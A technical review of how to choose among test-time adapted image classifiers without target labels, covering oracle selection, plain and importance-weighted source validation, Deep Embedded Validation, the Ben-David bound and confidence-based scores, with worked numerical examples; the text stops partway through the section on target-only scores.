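# Choosing Among Test-Time Adapted Models Without Target Labels: Source Validation and Disagreement

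## The problem of choosing an adapted model without labels

Test-time adaptation means updating a trained model on unlabelled data while it makes predictions on that data. Engineers use it when the data change after training. For example, an image classifier that does well on clear photographs may do badly on photographs taken in snow or fog, and one that does well on scans from one hospital may do badly on scans from another with different equipment. Labels for the new images rarely exist when the predictions are due. The source data are the labelled data used for the original training, and the target data are the shifted, unlabelled data on which the model is later used.

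Adaptation often improves a model but can make it far worse. Users must choose a method, a learning rate and a stopping point, and each combination gives a different model. If they had target labels, they could measure each model's accuracy and keep the best one, but without labels they need a proxy for accuracy.

Test-time adaptation methods now vary widely. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists some that update normalisation layers, prompts, small add-on weight matrices, the inputs, or every parameter of the model. Research on choosing among the adapted models has mostly studied image classifiers, where the true answer is easy to check afterwards.

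### The formal set-up

A source model $f_0$ returns a probability for each class given an input. Target inputs arrive in a stream of batches. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) represents an adaptation method as a function that takes $f_0$ and some unlabelled target inputs and returns a changed model. A method, its hyperparameters (settings the user fixes in advance, such as the learning rate) and a stopping point together define one candidate. The candidates form a pool $f_0, f_1, \dots, f_K$, which always includes the unadapted source model because the user can always choose not to adapt.

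The pool of candidate models grows quickly. In one set of experiments in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) tried ten hyperparameter settings for each method and saved twenty snapshots of each run, which gave 200 candidates for a single method on a single shift.

A selection criterion gives each candidate a score $S(f_k)$ without using target labels, and the user deploys the candidate with the highest score:

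$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k} S(f_k).$$

Some scores estimate accuracy in percent, while others have arbitrary units and only rank the candidates. In domain adaptation, an older field related to test-time adaptation, all the target data are usually available before deployment. Its term for a selection criterion is "validator", as in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022).

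Choosing a model is harder on a stream of inputs than the formula suggests. In episodic adaptation, the user resets the model after every batch, so a bad update harms only that batch, but each update uses only a few inputs. In continual adaptation, the updates carry forward, so each candidate keeps changing, and settings that look good after a hundred batches may have ruined the model after a thousand. The user can also choose again for every batch, with the unchanged model as one of the options. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) takes this approach, on the grounds that the user cannot tell when to adapt from an average gain over a whole test set.

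Studies also differ in when they make the choice. Jhawar and Wang consider criteria that must be applied before any adaptation has run. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, ran every configuration through the stream, accumulated most of the scores along the way and chose at the end. This takes more computation but provides more information for the choice.

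### What the methods change

The simplest methods change only the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature of a network using a mean and a variance stored from training. These stored values don't match the features of foggy images, so the user recomputes them from the target data. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports that this step alone raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 39.2 to 50.7 percent on corrupted images.

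TENT (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adds a training step that lowers the entropy of the model's predictions. The entropy of a prediction, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class, and low-entropy predictions tend to be right more often. For each batch, TENT recomputes the normalisation statistics and then adjusts the scale and shift parameters of the same layers, which make up less than 1 percent of the model. This cut the error on corrupted ImageNet images from 49.9 percent with recomputed statistics alone to 44.0 percent. On a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, it raised the error from 71.3 to 79.8 percent.

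In *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) proposed SHOT, which freezes the final classifier and retrains the feature extractor. Its information maximisation objective rewards predictions that are individually confident and, taken together, spread across the classes. SHOT also trains on pseudo-labels, which are guessed labels treated as true during training. It computes a centre for each class from the target features and gives each input the label of the nearest centre.

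A well-known failure of entropy minimisation is collapse, in which a model reaches very low entropy by confidently assigning nearly all inputs to one or a few classes. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a ResNet-50 collapsed under the strongest level of Gaussian noise, while the same procedure worked well at a middling level. The paper's method, SAR, leaves high-entropy inputs out of the updates and steers the weights towards regions where small changes have little effect. It restores the original weights if the running average of the entropy falls too low. EATA, from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), skips both high-entropy and redundant inputs, and penalises changes to weights that matter for the source data.

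These safeguards make it harder to choose a model, because each adds its own threshold or penalty strength. Cygert and colleagues had to search over two additional parameters for SAR and three for EATA, on top of learning rate and momentum.

### The benchmark datasets

Most experiments use artificial corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, covering noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each type has five levels, which makes 75 conditions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same treatment to two sets of 10,000 smaller images, with 10 and 100 classes respectively. The level sets the shift severity, which is how far the target data depart from the source data.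 Because the original images have labels, researchers can hide the labels during selection and then use them to evaluate the chosen model.

Other datasets contain shifts that were not generated by an algorithm. Office-Home has four domains (art, clip art, product pictures and real photographs), and training on one and testing on another gives twelve shifts. ImageNet-R holds 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Camelyon17 contains medical images. Results on the corruption sets may not carry over to such data. Ericsson and colleagues concluded from their Office-Home runs that success on synthetic benchmarks may not represent real adaptation problems.

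### Why ordinary validation fails

In supervised learning, the user measures every candidate model on held-back labelled data and keeps the best one. This works because the held-back examples come from the same distribution as the data the model will face. Under shift, the only labelled examples are source data. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), which You and colleagues first presented at a conference in 2019, states that performance on the source data is then no longer consistent with performance on the target data, and that target labels are missing in both training and selection. Adaptation also deliberately pulls the model towards the target data. In the EATA experiments, adapted models lost accuracy on uncorrupted images, so a drop on the source data need not mean that the adaptation went wrong.

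Watching the adaptation objective is not enough to choose a model either. In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) minimised entropy at three learning rates on a stream sorted by class. Two of the three models were collapsing, but the entropy curves showed no usable sign of it.

A user might instead borrow settings from another dataset that does have labels. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends a version of this, which is to tune on the extra corruption types that ImageNet-C holds in reserve and then keep those settings everywhere else. Boudiaf and colleagues tuned TENT separately on each of twelve scenarios and applied each choice to all twelve. Poorly matched settings lowered accuracy by up to 66 percentage points compared with no adaptation, and the drops were largest in streams that were sorted by class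 or had unequal class sizes. Borrowing is probably reasonable when the user knows that the new stream resembles the one used for tuning.

Much published work avoided this problem by tuning on the target test labels. This practice is called oracle selection, and it picks the candidate with the best true target accuracy. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, reviewed 49 conference papers on domain adaptation and found official code for 35. In 30 of those 35, the code selected models using the full set of target labels. Six papers reported using reverse validation, importance-weighted cross-validation or deep embedded validation, which need no target labels, but the code for five of them used the labels anyway.

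Accuracy under oracle selection is a legitimate upper bound, since it measures what a method could reach if the choice were perfect, and experiments on selection criteria need it as a reference point. But it overstates what users can obtain, because they cannot make that choice. It also distorts comparisons between methods. A method with many hyperparameters gives the oracle more candidates to choose from, and is judged by its best configuration, however rare. Cygert and colleagues raise this objection to a 2023 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues that ranked adaptation methods by oracle selection.

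The problem persists. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) chooses its own model without labels, but compares it with rival methods that report their best target accuracy as measured with labels. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), on medical images, describes grid search as infeasible because there is no validation set. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) still lists model selection as unresolved.

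### How to judge a criterion

Let $a_k$ be the true target accuracy of candidate $k$, and let $\hat{a}_k$ be a criterion's estimate of it. Researchers use three measures of a criterion's quality, all of which need the target labels and so can be used only in experiments.

Selection regret is the accuracy lost by choosing the criterion's candidate instead of the best one, $\max_k a_k - a_{\hat{k}}$. Estimation error is the average absolute difference between $\hat{a}_k$ and $a_k$ over the pool. Rank correlation compares the criterion's ordering of the candidates with their ordering by true accuracy, and runs from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The usual version is Spearman's. When there are no ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum_k d_k^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of candidate $k$ and $n$ is the number of candidates.

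Suppose that, in a pool of four models, two adapted models improve on the source model and a third has collapsed.

| Candidate | True accuracy (%) | Estimate by criterion X | Estimate by criterion Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model A | 70 | 90 | 65 |
| Adapted model B | 66 | 86 | 69 |
| Unadapted source model | 61 | 81 | 60 |
| Collapsed model | 15 | 35 | 16 |

Criterion X is wrong by the same 20 points on every candidate, so its estimation error is 20. This constant offset preserves the ranking, so the rank correlation is 1, the user deploys model A, and the regret is 0. Criterion Y is wrong by 5, 3, 1 and 1 points, so its estimation error is 2.5. Its two largest errors fall on the two best candidates, in opposite directions, and reverse their order. The rank correlation is 0.8, the user deploys model B, and the regret is 4 points.

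X is the better criterion for choosing a model from this pool. It is dangerous for deciding whether any of these models is good enough to use, because its user would expect nine correct answers in ten and get seven. Jhawar and Wang draw the same distinction in theory, where knowing every candidate's error is a stronger condition than knowing which candidate is best.

A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee low regret either. If a criterion orders twenty candidates perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, Spearman's coefficient is still 0.71, but the user deploys the worst model in the pool. A confidence-based criterion does roughly this when one candidate has collapsed. In the experiments of Cygert and colleagues on CIFAR-100-C, choosing TENT's settings by lowest entropy gave 5.3 percent accuracy, compared with 60.2 percent for the oracle's choice and 53.6 percent for the unadapted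 model. Including the source model in the pool protects the user only if the criterion ranks it above any collapsed candidates.

Regret can also mislead, because it depends on the pool of candidates. If all the candidates are about equally good, even a random pick has low regret. It therefore helps to report the accuracy of the unadapted model and of the median candidate alongside regret, as Cygert and colleagues do.

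### What each family of criteria needs

Source validation needs labelled source data at selection time. The plain version computes each candidate's error on held-out source examples. The reweighted version also needs unlabelled target inputs to determine which source examples resemble them. Neither version can be used when privacy or storage constraints make the source data unavailable, which is the situation SHOT was designed for.

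Disagreement criteria compare the predictions of several models on the same target inputs. The models can be separately trained networks, the candidates themselves, or randomly altered copies of one candidate. AETTA uses randomly altered copies. According to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), it estimates accuracy from the disagreement between predictions under dropout, which randomly switches off units in the network.

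The remaining criteria need only the candidate model and its target inputs. They measure how confident the model's predictions are, how stable those predictions are when the image changes slightly, or how neatly the model's features cluster. These criteria are the easiest to apply, but the user cannot check their scores against anything outside the candidate's own outputs.

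## Validation on labelled source data, plain and reweighted

To validate candidates on source data, the user sets aside $n$ labelled source examples $(x_i, y_i)$ before training, and later runs each candidate on them and counts the mistakes. The result is the plain source validation risk:

$$\hat{R}_S(f_k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_k(x_i) \neq y_i].$$

Here $\hat{y}_k(x)$ is the class to which candidate $f_k$ gives the highest probability, and the bracket equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The user deploys the candidate with the lowest risk. The validation examples must stay out of both training and adaptation. RMT, one of the methods Cygert and colleagues tested, replays source data during adaptation, and its source risk would be too low if the replayed data included the validation examples.

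### Testing a model that keeps changing

In continual adaptation the model changes after every batch, so the user has to decide when to test it. Cygert and colleagues used batches of ten images, so testing on 1,000 source images after each batch would have meant processing a hundred source images for every target image. To save computation, they measured source accuracy only once, at the end of the stream.

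A single test at the end measures only the final model, though, and by then the user has already acted on predictions from all the earlier versions. A candidate that did well for most of the stream and failed near the end gets the score of a failed model. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates accuracy on every batch in order to reset a model whose accuracy seems to be dropping. A user could run source validation every hundred batches for the same purpose. With the numbers above, that only doubles the number of images to process, but a failure could go unnoticed for up to a hundred batches.

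If the network has batch-normalisation layers, the user must also decide which mean and variance to apply to the source images. TENT normalises each target batch with that batch's own statistics. If the user treats source batches the same way, the layers use source statistics, and the test measures only how adaptation changed the learned parameters. If the user instead freezes the statistics from recent foggy batches, the layers apply them to clear source images, and the error rises even when the parameters are fine.

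Whether normalisation statistics are recomputed on source data before validation can change the ranking. If a candidate differs from the source model only in these statistics, recomputing them on large source batches makes the two networks almost identical, with almost the same source error. Yet Schneider and colleagues found that changing only these statistics raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by more than eleven points. Recomputing is probably the better default because it matches how the model runs in use, but source validation then can't distinguish between these two candidates.

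### When source error gives the right order

Write $R_S(f_k)$ and $R_T(f_k)$ for a candidate's true error rates on source and target data. The difference between them is the candidate's gap:

$$R_T(f_k) = R_S(f_k) + g_k.$$

A gap that is the same for every candidate is only a constant offset and does no harm to selection. Trouble comes when the gap varies. Let $f_{\hat{k}}$ be the candidate with the lowest source error and $f_{k^*}$ the one with the lowest target error. Since $R_S(f_{\hat{k}}) \leq R_S(f_{k^*})$, the selection regret satisfies

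$$R_T(f_{\hat{k}}) - R_T(f_{k^*}) \leq g_{\hat{k}} - g_{k^*}.$$

So, apart from sampling error, the user can lose at most the difference between the two gaps.

Suppose 90 percent of the source images are clear and 10 percent are foggy, while 30 percent of the target images are clear and 70 percent are foggy. Two candidates have the following error rates, in percent.

| Candidate | Clear images | Foggy images | Source error | Target error | Gap |
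|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 40 | 8.5 | 29.5 | 21 |
| Model B | 10 | 20 | 11 | 17 | 6 |

A user who selects by source error picks A and loses 12.5 points. The share of foggy images rises by 60 percentage points from source to target, so the gap between each candidate's source and target error is 0.6 times its extra error on foggy images, which is 35 points for A and 10 for B.

Cygert and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether real candidates behave like A and B. Some studies found a linear relation between source and target accuracy, which would keep the order intact, and others contradict that finding.

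### The Ben-David bound

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a classical upper bound on the gap. The bound applies to models with two possible outputs, drawn from a fixed class $\mathcal{H}$, and uses two quantities besides the source error.

One is a divergence between the source and target inputs. For any two models $h$ and $h'$ in the class, let $\epsilon_S(h,h')$ and $\epsilon_T(h,h')$ be the rates at which they disagree on source and target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest possible change in that rate:

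$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left|\epsilon_S(h,h') - \epsilon_T(h,h')\right|.$$

The other is $\lambda$, the smallest value of $R_S(h) + R_T(h)$ that any single model in the class can reach. It is small when some model does well on both kinds of data. The bound is

$$R_T(h) \leq R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda.$$

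The proof combines three inequalities. Let $h^*$ be the model that attains $\lambda$. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target. That disagreement is at most their disagreement on the source plus half the divergence. Their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

A user can estimate the divergence from unlabelled data, and the full theorem adds a term for the sampling error in that estimate. But neither the divergence nor $\lambda$ depends on $h$, so ranking candidates in the class by the bound is the same as ranking them by source error. In the fog example, if the class contains two models that disagree only on foggy images, half the divergence is 60 points. The bound is then 68.5 percent plus $\lambda$ for A and 71 percent plus $\lambda$ for B. The bound holds for both models but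 ranks them in the wrong order.

Applying the bound to each candidate's internal features would still not let us rank the candidates. Adaptation changes these features, so the divergence would differ between candidates, but so would $\lambda$, which nobody can compute without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues were asking when training on source data can be expected to work at all, and a bound over a whole class suits that question.

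### Collapsed and specialised models

Source labels are very good for detecting collapse, which selection by confidence favours. A model that predicts the same class for every input is right on only 1 percent of a validation set with 100 equally common classes. In Cygert and colleagues' CIFAR-100-C runs, choosing TENT's settings by source accuracy gave 59.9 percent target accuracy, while choosing them by entropy gave 5.3 percent.

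Source validation's estimate of target accuracy was off by 18 to 30 points on average when Lee and colleagues adapted models to one corruption at a time.

Plain source validation can penalise a model for adapting well. Because a network has limited capacity, an update that improves its accuracy on foggy images may reduce its accuracy on clear ones. This is a good trade if the target is mostly foggy, but a mostly clear validation set reflects the drop and hardly any of the gain. If the pool includes the unadapted model, which was trained to make source error small, plain source validation tends to favour no adaptation or the smallest learning rate on offer. A careful user might therefore use it to discard candidates whose source error has risen dramatically, and rank the rest by some other criterion.

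### Reweighting the source examples

Model B loses on the source data because foggy images are rare there. If the user knew how common they are in the target, they could give each foggy validation image more weight. Importance weighting does this for inputs in general. It assumes covariate shift, which means that the probability of each label given an input stays the same, $p_T(y \mid x) = p_S(y \mid x)$, and only the frequencies of the inputs change, from $p_S(x)$ to $p_T(x)$.

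The importance weight of an input is $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. Let $\ell(f(x),y)$ be the loss, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Then

$$R_T(f) = \int \sum_y \ell(f(x),y)\, p_T(y \mid x)\, p_T(x)\, dx = \int \sum_y w(x)\, \ell(f(x),y)\, p_S(y \mid x)\, p_S(x)\, dx = \mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)].$$

The middle step replaces $p_T(y \mid x)$ with $p_S(y \mid x)$, because the two are equal under covariate shift. It also multiplies and divides by $p_S(x)$, which requires the source to contain every kind of input in the target. The last expression is an average over source data, so labelled source examples are enough to estimate it.

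In the fog example, clear images get weight $0.3/0.9 = 1/3$ and foggy images get weight $0.7/0.1 = 7$. The weighted error of A is $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 5 + 0.1 \times 7 \times 40 = 29.5$ percent, and the same calculation for B gives 17 percent. These are the true target errors, and the user now picks B.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few foggy images now carry most of the weight. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} + 0.1 \times 49 = 5$, so 1,000 validation images are equivalent to about 200 equally weighted ones. The standard error rises from 0.9 to 4.3 points for A and from 1.0 to 3.1 points for B. The estimates are still precise enough to separate these two models, but probably not two candidates that differ by a couple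 of points.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, turned the identity into a selection method. Ordinary cross-validation splits the labelled data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each part. The weighted version multiplies each test loss by $w(x)$.

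The proof covers the case where each part of the split is a single example. On average, the weighted score then equals the target risk of a model trained on $n-1$ examples, which is close to the risk we want to estimate. The proof holds for any loss, type of model or learning method, so it also covers neural networks and the simple count of mistakes. With a large source set, one held-out set is enough and nothing needs retraining. This matters for adapted models, because repeating the whole adaptation for every split would take a lot of computation.

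Sugiyama and colleagues compared the weighted score with ordinary cross-validation on a toy regression problem, where the source inputs centred on 1 and the target inputs on 2. Each method was used to choose how strongly to weight the training data. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.077 with the weighted score, 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 with the best choice. The difference was smaller in a toy classification problem, where 10.8 percent of test points were misclassified with the weighted score, 13.2 percent with ordinary cross-validation and 9.0 percent with the best choice.

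They also tried weighted cross-validation on 14 recordings of brain activity from five people. A classifier had to identify which of two movements a person intended, and the signals drifted between sessions. Weighted cross-validation beat ordinary cross-validation on three recordings and tied on the other eleven. For each person, the gains tended to come where the drift was larger.

These problems were easy compared with image classification because the inputs had at most six dimensions, so fitting a bell curve to each set of inputs gave usable weights, and because the target data mostly fell in regions with at least some source data. Sugiyama and colleagues pointed out that an estimate can be right on average and still lead to bad choices if it varies too much.

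### Deep Embedded Validation

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* adapts the idea to deep networks. Photographs have too many dimensions to estimate $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ directly, and the source and target may hardly overlap. Its method, Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), computes the weights from each candidate's features, the internal representation just before the final classifier.

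The reason for using features has to do with variance. In its simplest form, the bound that the paper takes from earlier work says that the variance of a single weighted loss is at most

$$\sum_x \frac{p_T(x)^2}{p_S(x)} - R_T(f)^2.$$

The sum is the average squared weight, which was 5 in the fog example. It stays fixed as long as the weights depend on the raw inputs. Domain adaptation usually makes the source and target features more similar, so weights that depend on the features should vary less.

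For each candidate, DEV begins by running three sets of inputs through the feature extractor: the source training data, the source validation data and the unlabelled target data. It then trains a small two-layer classifier $M$ to tell source training features, labelled 1, from target features, labelled 0. By Bayes' rule, the output of this domain classifier gives the weight of a validation example with features $z$:

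$$w(z) = \frac{n_{\text{source}}}{n_{\text{target}}} \cdot \frac{1 - M(z)}{M(z)}.$$

Suppose the two sets are equally large and the features show only whether an image is foggy. One in eight foggy images comes from the source, so a good domain classifier outputs 0.125 for them, and the weight is $0.875/0.125 = 7$. For clear images it outputs 0.75, and the weight is $1/3$. Both weights match those above, and this method doesn't require estimating a density.

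DEV next multiplies each validation loss by its weight and adds a correction called a control variate. The true average weight is 1 in any problem. If the average in the validation sample is higher than 1, the sample happens to contain too many target-like examples, and the estimate is probably off in a predictable direction. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat{R}_{\text{DEV}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \eta\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i - 1\right), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w\ell, w)}{\operatorname{Var}(w)}.$$

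With the best $\eta$, the variance falls to $1 - \rho^2$ times its old value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the weighted loss and the weight.

Suppose the 1,000 validation images include 120 foggy ones instead of the expected 100. If model A makes mistakes at its usual rates, its weighted error is 35.1 percent and the average weight is 1.13. The formula gives $\eta = -0.4175$, and the correction brings the estimate back to 29.5 percent. The correction is exact here because the example has only two kinds of image. The mistakes themselves still vary by chance, so the standard error falls only from 4.3 to 3.4 points for A and from 3.1 to 2.8 for B.

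### The 2019 experiments

The 2019 experiments on DEV used domain adaptation methods, which train on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together. Each method's candidates combined five learning rates with several values of the method's own hyperparameters. The table gives the target accuracy, in percent, of the candidate each criterion picked.

| Data and adaptation method | Plain source risk | Importance-weighted validation | DEV | Oracle selection |
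|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA, rendered images to photographs (MCD) | 66.36 | 54.72 | 72.42 | 72.55 |
| Office-31, shop pictures and photographs (CDAN) | 82.58 | 83.69 | 87.75 | 88.16 |
| Office-31 with some classes missing from the target (PADA) | 87.23 | 89.36 | 93.15 | 93.34 |
| Three sets of digit images (GTA) | 85.18 | not run | 94.22 | 94.50 |

Plain source risk did well when the source and target domains looked alike. Office-31 includes photographs of the same objects taken with a digital SLR camera and with a webcam. Source risk came within 1.4 points of the oracle in both directions between these two sets. It fell short of the oracle by 7.4 points from shop pictures to webcam photographs, and by 15.9 points from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits.

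On VisDA, importance-weighted validation picked a model almost 12 points less accurate than the one picked by plain source risk. Its weights were unstable because they came from the features of a standard pretrained network, in which rendered images and photographs lie far apart. Switching to adapted features raised the accuracy to 70.22 percent, and the control variate added the remaining 2.2 points.

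In the runs with missing classes, good weights should be low for source classes that never occur in the target, and most were. The exception was "desktop computer", which got a high weight because the network confused desktop computers with the laptops and monitors in the target.

DEV finished within half a point of the oracle in every row, but the conditions were easier than in test-time adaptation. All these candidates kept training on source labels, so their source behaviour could not drift far, and all the target data were available in advance. On a stream, the user would have to store target inputs and train a new domain classifier for every candidate and every snapshot that might be deployed.

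The reweighted risk is also unbiased in feature space only if the distribution of labels given features is the same in source and target, which covariate shift in the inputs does not guarantee. Suppose an adapted model gives foggy dogs the features of clear wolves, and foggy wolves the features of clear dogs. If the two animals are equally common, source and target features can have identical distributions. In that case the domain classifier cannot tell source from target, every weight is 1, and DEV returns the plain source risk even though the model gets every foggy animal wrong. An adaptation method that aligns features makes the weights steadier, but it can also remove the differences between source and target that reweighting relies on to correct the risk estimate.

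A collapsed model is less of a problem. If it gives all images nearly the same features, the weights are again near 1, so the estimate is close to the model's source error, which is high.

### Targets that the source does not cover

Reweighting can only change how much each example the user already has counts. Suppose that 0.1 percent of source images are foggy. A validation set of 500 images then has a 61 percent chance of containing none. If it contains none, each clear image gets a weight of about 0.3, and the estimated errors are 1.5 percent for A and 3 percent for B. Both models look excellent, and the user wrongly picks A. The user can check for this problem without labels, because the average weight should be close to 1 and here it is about 0.3.

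The corruption benchmarks are an extreme case of this. A model trained on ordinary photographs has seen few or no images with the artificial noise of ImageNet-C, so in the space of raw images there is almost nothing to reweight. Reweighted validation therefore has to use features in which noisy and clean images overlap, and it then has the same problem as with the dogs and wolves.

### Inputs whose meaning has changed

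In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested reweighting when its central assumption fails. Their model predicts which customers of a music streaming service will let their subscriptions lapse. In one scenario, customers listen less, but the relation between activity and lapsing stays the same, so covariate shift is plausible. In another, a database fault sets the recorded activity of a random half of the customers to zero, although they listen as much as before. The recorded data shift towards low activity in both scenarios, but after the fault a zero no longer marks a customer who is likely to leave.

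The table shows each method's error in estimating the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1. Optimal transport makes the opposite assumption to reweighting. It assumes that only the way the data is recorded has changed, so it matches each new record to an old labelled one and copies the label over.

| What changed | No correction | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
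| Customers' habits | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighted validation was nearly perfect when its assumption held, but worse than plain validation when it did not. The user could not determine from the unlabelled data alone whether the assumption held.

Leest and colleagues propose a remedy that uses information about the data pipeline. They reproduce the known fault on the old labelled data, then reweight using only the variables that the fault did not affect. On twelve tabular datasets with missing values, the average error in the F1 score was 4.8 points with no correction, 4.0 with reweighting and 2.6 with the combined method. On the subscription data with out-of-date activity records, reweighting raised the error from 11.4 to 17.0 points, and the combined method lowered it to 8.5. On loan defaults with missing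 values, however, the uncorrected F1 estimate was slightly better than the combined method's. The faults in these tests were simulated, and the method was given full information about them.

Image corruption is more like the database fault than the change in habits, because the object and its label stay the same and only the recording changes. If users know what the corruption is, they may therefore do better to apply it to labelled source images and test the candidates on those than to reweight clean images. Users of test-time adaptation often don't know this.

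The label rule also changes under label shift, where classes become more or less common but the images within each class stay the same. Sugiyama and colleagues showed that their method still works if the weight becomes $P_T(y)/P_S(y)$, the ratio of the class frequencies. If a disease makes up 10 percent of the source cases and 50 percent of the target cases, each of its source examples gets a weight of five. Without target labels, the user has to estimate the target frequencies, and the correction doesn't account for changes within a class.

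### One ranking for every target

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) shows how source error behaves when changes within a class matter. Mohammad and Younis chose among 21 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The questions asked whether an object was present, and some were misleading because the scene suggested an object that was not there, such as a remote control in a living room. The candidates were trained separately rather than adapted from one model, but choosing among them has the same form as choosing among adapted models.

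Selecting by source error gave the same model on all 87 test sets, because a model's source error doesn't depend on the target. When one model is better on one target and the other is better on a second, any fixed ranking of the two is wrong on one of those targets. Adapting the models to each target only partly solves this, because the user still evaluates them all on the same source examples.

On test sets with random objects, where few questions were misleading, the fixed choice scored an average of 1.6 points below the best candidate. Where 80 percent of the questions were misleading, the gap was 13.6 points on the OpenImages image collection and 12.5 on Objects365. Reweighting the "yes" and "no" questions to their true proportions in the target did not help, and on OpenImages it widened the gap to 21.2 points.

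Mohammad and Younis replace the fixed ranking with an estimate of each model's gap. They erase an object from 100 labelled source images, leave its surroundings in place, and ask the model whether the object is there. The extra error compared with a question about an unrelated absent object is the model's reliance on the scene. A separate detector estimates from the target images what share of the questions are misleading. The score is

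$$\text{source error} + \text{reliance} \times \text{share of misleading questions}.$$

The fog example has the same structure. If $d$ is the share of foggy images, A's error is $5 + 35d$ percent and B's is $10 + 10d$ percent. The two errors are equal at $d = 0.2$. The source data lie on one side of that point and the target data on the other, so the two models rank differently on source and target.

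This score cut the loss to 0.8 points on OpenImages and 0.4 on Objects365. In a test on new images from these two collections, with the predictions fixed in advance, the chosen model's error fell from 30.4 to 18.8 percent. The predicted gain did not appear on COCO, a third collection, because nearly all the candidates answered the misleading questions correctly. The method isn't fully label-free, because calibrating the detector took between 650 and 1,200 labelled target items.

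Mohammad and Younis also tried Mandoline, which reweights labelled source data along features the user specifies. On OpenImages, Mandoline ranked the models much better overall than their own score did, with a rank correlation of 0.82 against 0.46. But it put a worse model first, losing 3.2 points where their score lost 0.8. The pattern was the same on Objects365. For a user who deploys only one model, their score is the better choice here, despite its lower correlation.

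### When the source data are out of reach

All of these methods need source data, which Lee and colleagues treat as normally unavailable in test-time adaptation. For example, a hospital that receives a trained model may have no right to see the scans it was trained on.

Storing source features instead of images does not solve the problem for most methods, because adaptation changes the layers that compute the features, which makes the stored ones out of date. The model's developer could instead supply a small validation set cleared for release, or test the candidates for the user. Testing by the developer is slow on a live stream, and an adapted model may reveal information about the user's data to the developer.

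## Scores computed from target predictions alone

A hospital that receives only a trained model can still run every candidate on its own scans. For $N$ target inputs and $C$ classes, each candidate's outputs form an $N \times C$ prediction matrix $P$, whose row $p_i$ holds the candidate's probability for each class on input $i$. Most target-only scores depend only on $P$, though some also need the model's features or its predictions on altered images.

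### Confidence and variety

Mean entropy is the simplest score, and lower is better:

$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i).$$

It assumes that few inputs lie near the boundaries between classes, so that a good model is rarely unsure.

Information maximisation, the objective that SHOT trains on, also works as a score. It subtracts the mean entropy from the entropy of the average prediction $\bar{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i$:

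$$\text{IM} = H(\bar{p}) - \bar{H}.$$

The first term is largest when the predictions, taken together, cover all classes equally. The score therefore assumes that the target classes are about equally common.

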